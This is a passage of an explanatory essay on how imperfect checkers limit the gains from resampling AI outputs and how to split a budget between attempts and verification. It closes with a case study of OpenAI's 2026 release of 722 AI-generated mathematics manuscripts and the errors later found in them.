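A developer can also raise the share of questions that get an accepted answer by letting the policy try again whenever the checker rejects an attempt. This works well if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, because rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed why retrying has a limit when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

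On a single question, let *q* be the probability that an attempt is correct, *b* the checker's false reject rate and *s* the overall probability that it accepts an attempt. Iyengar gives the probability that the policy ends up with a correct accepted answer within *N* attempts:

*q*(1 − *b*)/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, the chance that an accepted answer is correct, doesn't depend on the number of attempts, *N*. The second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, approaches 1 as *N* grows. With more attempts, the policy therefore gets accepted answers to more questions, but the accepted answer to a given question is no more likely to be correct.

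Overall reliability can even fall, because the extra answers are mostly to hard questions. Suppose that of 100 questions, 50 are easy, with 70% of attempts correct, and 50 are hard, with 10% correct. If the checker has the same error rates as the supervisor in the running example, an accepted answer is correct 87.5% of the time on an easy question and 25% on a hard one.

| Attempts allowed | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Share of answers that are wrong | Correct minus wrong |
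|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 33% | 18 |
| 2 | 48 | 28 | 37% | 20 |
| 5 | 55 | 40 | 42% | 15 |
| 10 | 56 | 43 | 44% | 13 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts use no resources.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real code. They had each model write at least 200 programs for every HumanEval problem, used the original tests as the checker, and used the much larger HumanEval+ test set to determine which programs were correct. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If the penalty was high enough, the best number could be zero for a weak model, meaning the developer would do better not to use it. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed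 the original tests were wrong.

That finding is compatible with the evidence that checkers miss more of a strong model's mistakes, because the two results use different denominators. On HumanEval+, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. At those rates, if a weak model were right on 10% of its attempts and a strong one on 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted programs would be more reliable because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

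A stricter checker can make accepted answers more reliable if the policy is allowed more attempts. Suppose the developer raises the threshold so that the checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a hard question, an accepted answer is now correct 57% of the time instead of 25%, but the policy needs an average of 9.5 attempts to get one accepted, up from 2.8. How much the extra computation improves accuracy depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold changes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues with working out how this curve governs the trade-off between accuracy and computation. If a checker accepts the policy's worst mistakes at every threshold, more computation will not remove them.

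### Dividing a fixed budget

Attempts and verdicts both cost money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on each. Iyengar's experiments suggest that no fixed rule works everywhere. On MATH-500, taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made accepted answers less reliable on most questions but hardly changed the final success rate. On GPQA, the same change raised the final success rate by 1.2 points when the policy made four attempts and by 4.8 points when it made 64.

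How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts allowed. In software repair, an agent fixed 32.5% of problems when it had one attempt and submitted it unchecked. Requiring a language-model checker to give the repair at least a 50% probability of being correct lowered that to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent couldn't try again. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

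Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small pilot to choose how to divide the budget. The developer collects several attempts at each of a set of questions, labels each attempt as correct or wrong, and records the checker's verdicts. SPLIT uses this data to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty, how often the checker errs, and how strongly its repeated verdicts are correlated. It then predicts the success rate of each way of dividing the budget and picks the one with the highest rate.

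On new questions from the same benchmarks, SPLIT's choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. SPLIT's shortfall was 1.2 to 4.8 times as large when it assumed that errors were independent instead of allowing for correlation.

Repeated attempts help less than expected partly because problems vary so much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B was correct on an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. They did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helps less than expected for the same reason. Gemma-7B would have raised success by five percentage points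 if the two models failed independently, but the increase was only 1.6.

A pilot is a sensible use of scarce labels because the same few hundred answers inform every later decision. But it requires ground truth, and its estimates apply only to the policy and checker it tested, so Iyengar recommends measuring the checker again whenever the policy changes.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

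On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced mathematical results from an unreleased model, along with Lean formalizations of many of the proofs. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems.

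Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, close to the 40% covered by formal proof in the running example. If each family has one main result, about 216 had no formalization. OpenAI warned that some of these unformalized results could contain errors.

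A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit.

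The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of its error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking a random sample of the unformalized results would give a better estimate, but it would take a lot of work. Even if experts fully checked 30 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

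Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. These matter for judging the unformalized results because each one is another chance to accept a flawed proof. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a flawed proof for each of the others. An informal check that accepted only 2% of the flawed proofs would still add 74 flawed proofs to the 300 correct ones.

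Formal verification may also cover a smaller share of manuscripts in some fields than it does overall. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant and found one that was formally verified. His selection wasn't random, so it can't replace a proper count. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. OpenAI would then have announced fewer manuscripts at the start, but readers could have relied on them more.

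Mathematicians can't quickly make up the difference. Writing a result took the model the equivalent of a few hours, while one mathematician reportedly couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem at all. The sign error suggests that mathematicians should first check the results that many others depend on, since finding one mistake there can settle the status of several manuscripts.

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the written proof that comes with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean formalization. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the code doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and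 OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean's kernel has checked a different proof from the one mathematicians have been reading. Finding such a mismatch requires comparing the code with the text, which for the October release would add to the work of the same few experts.
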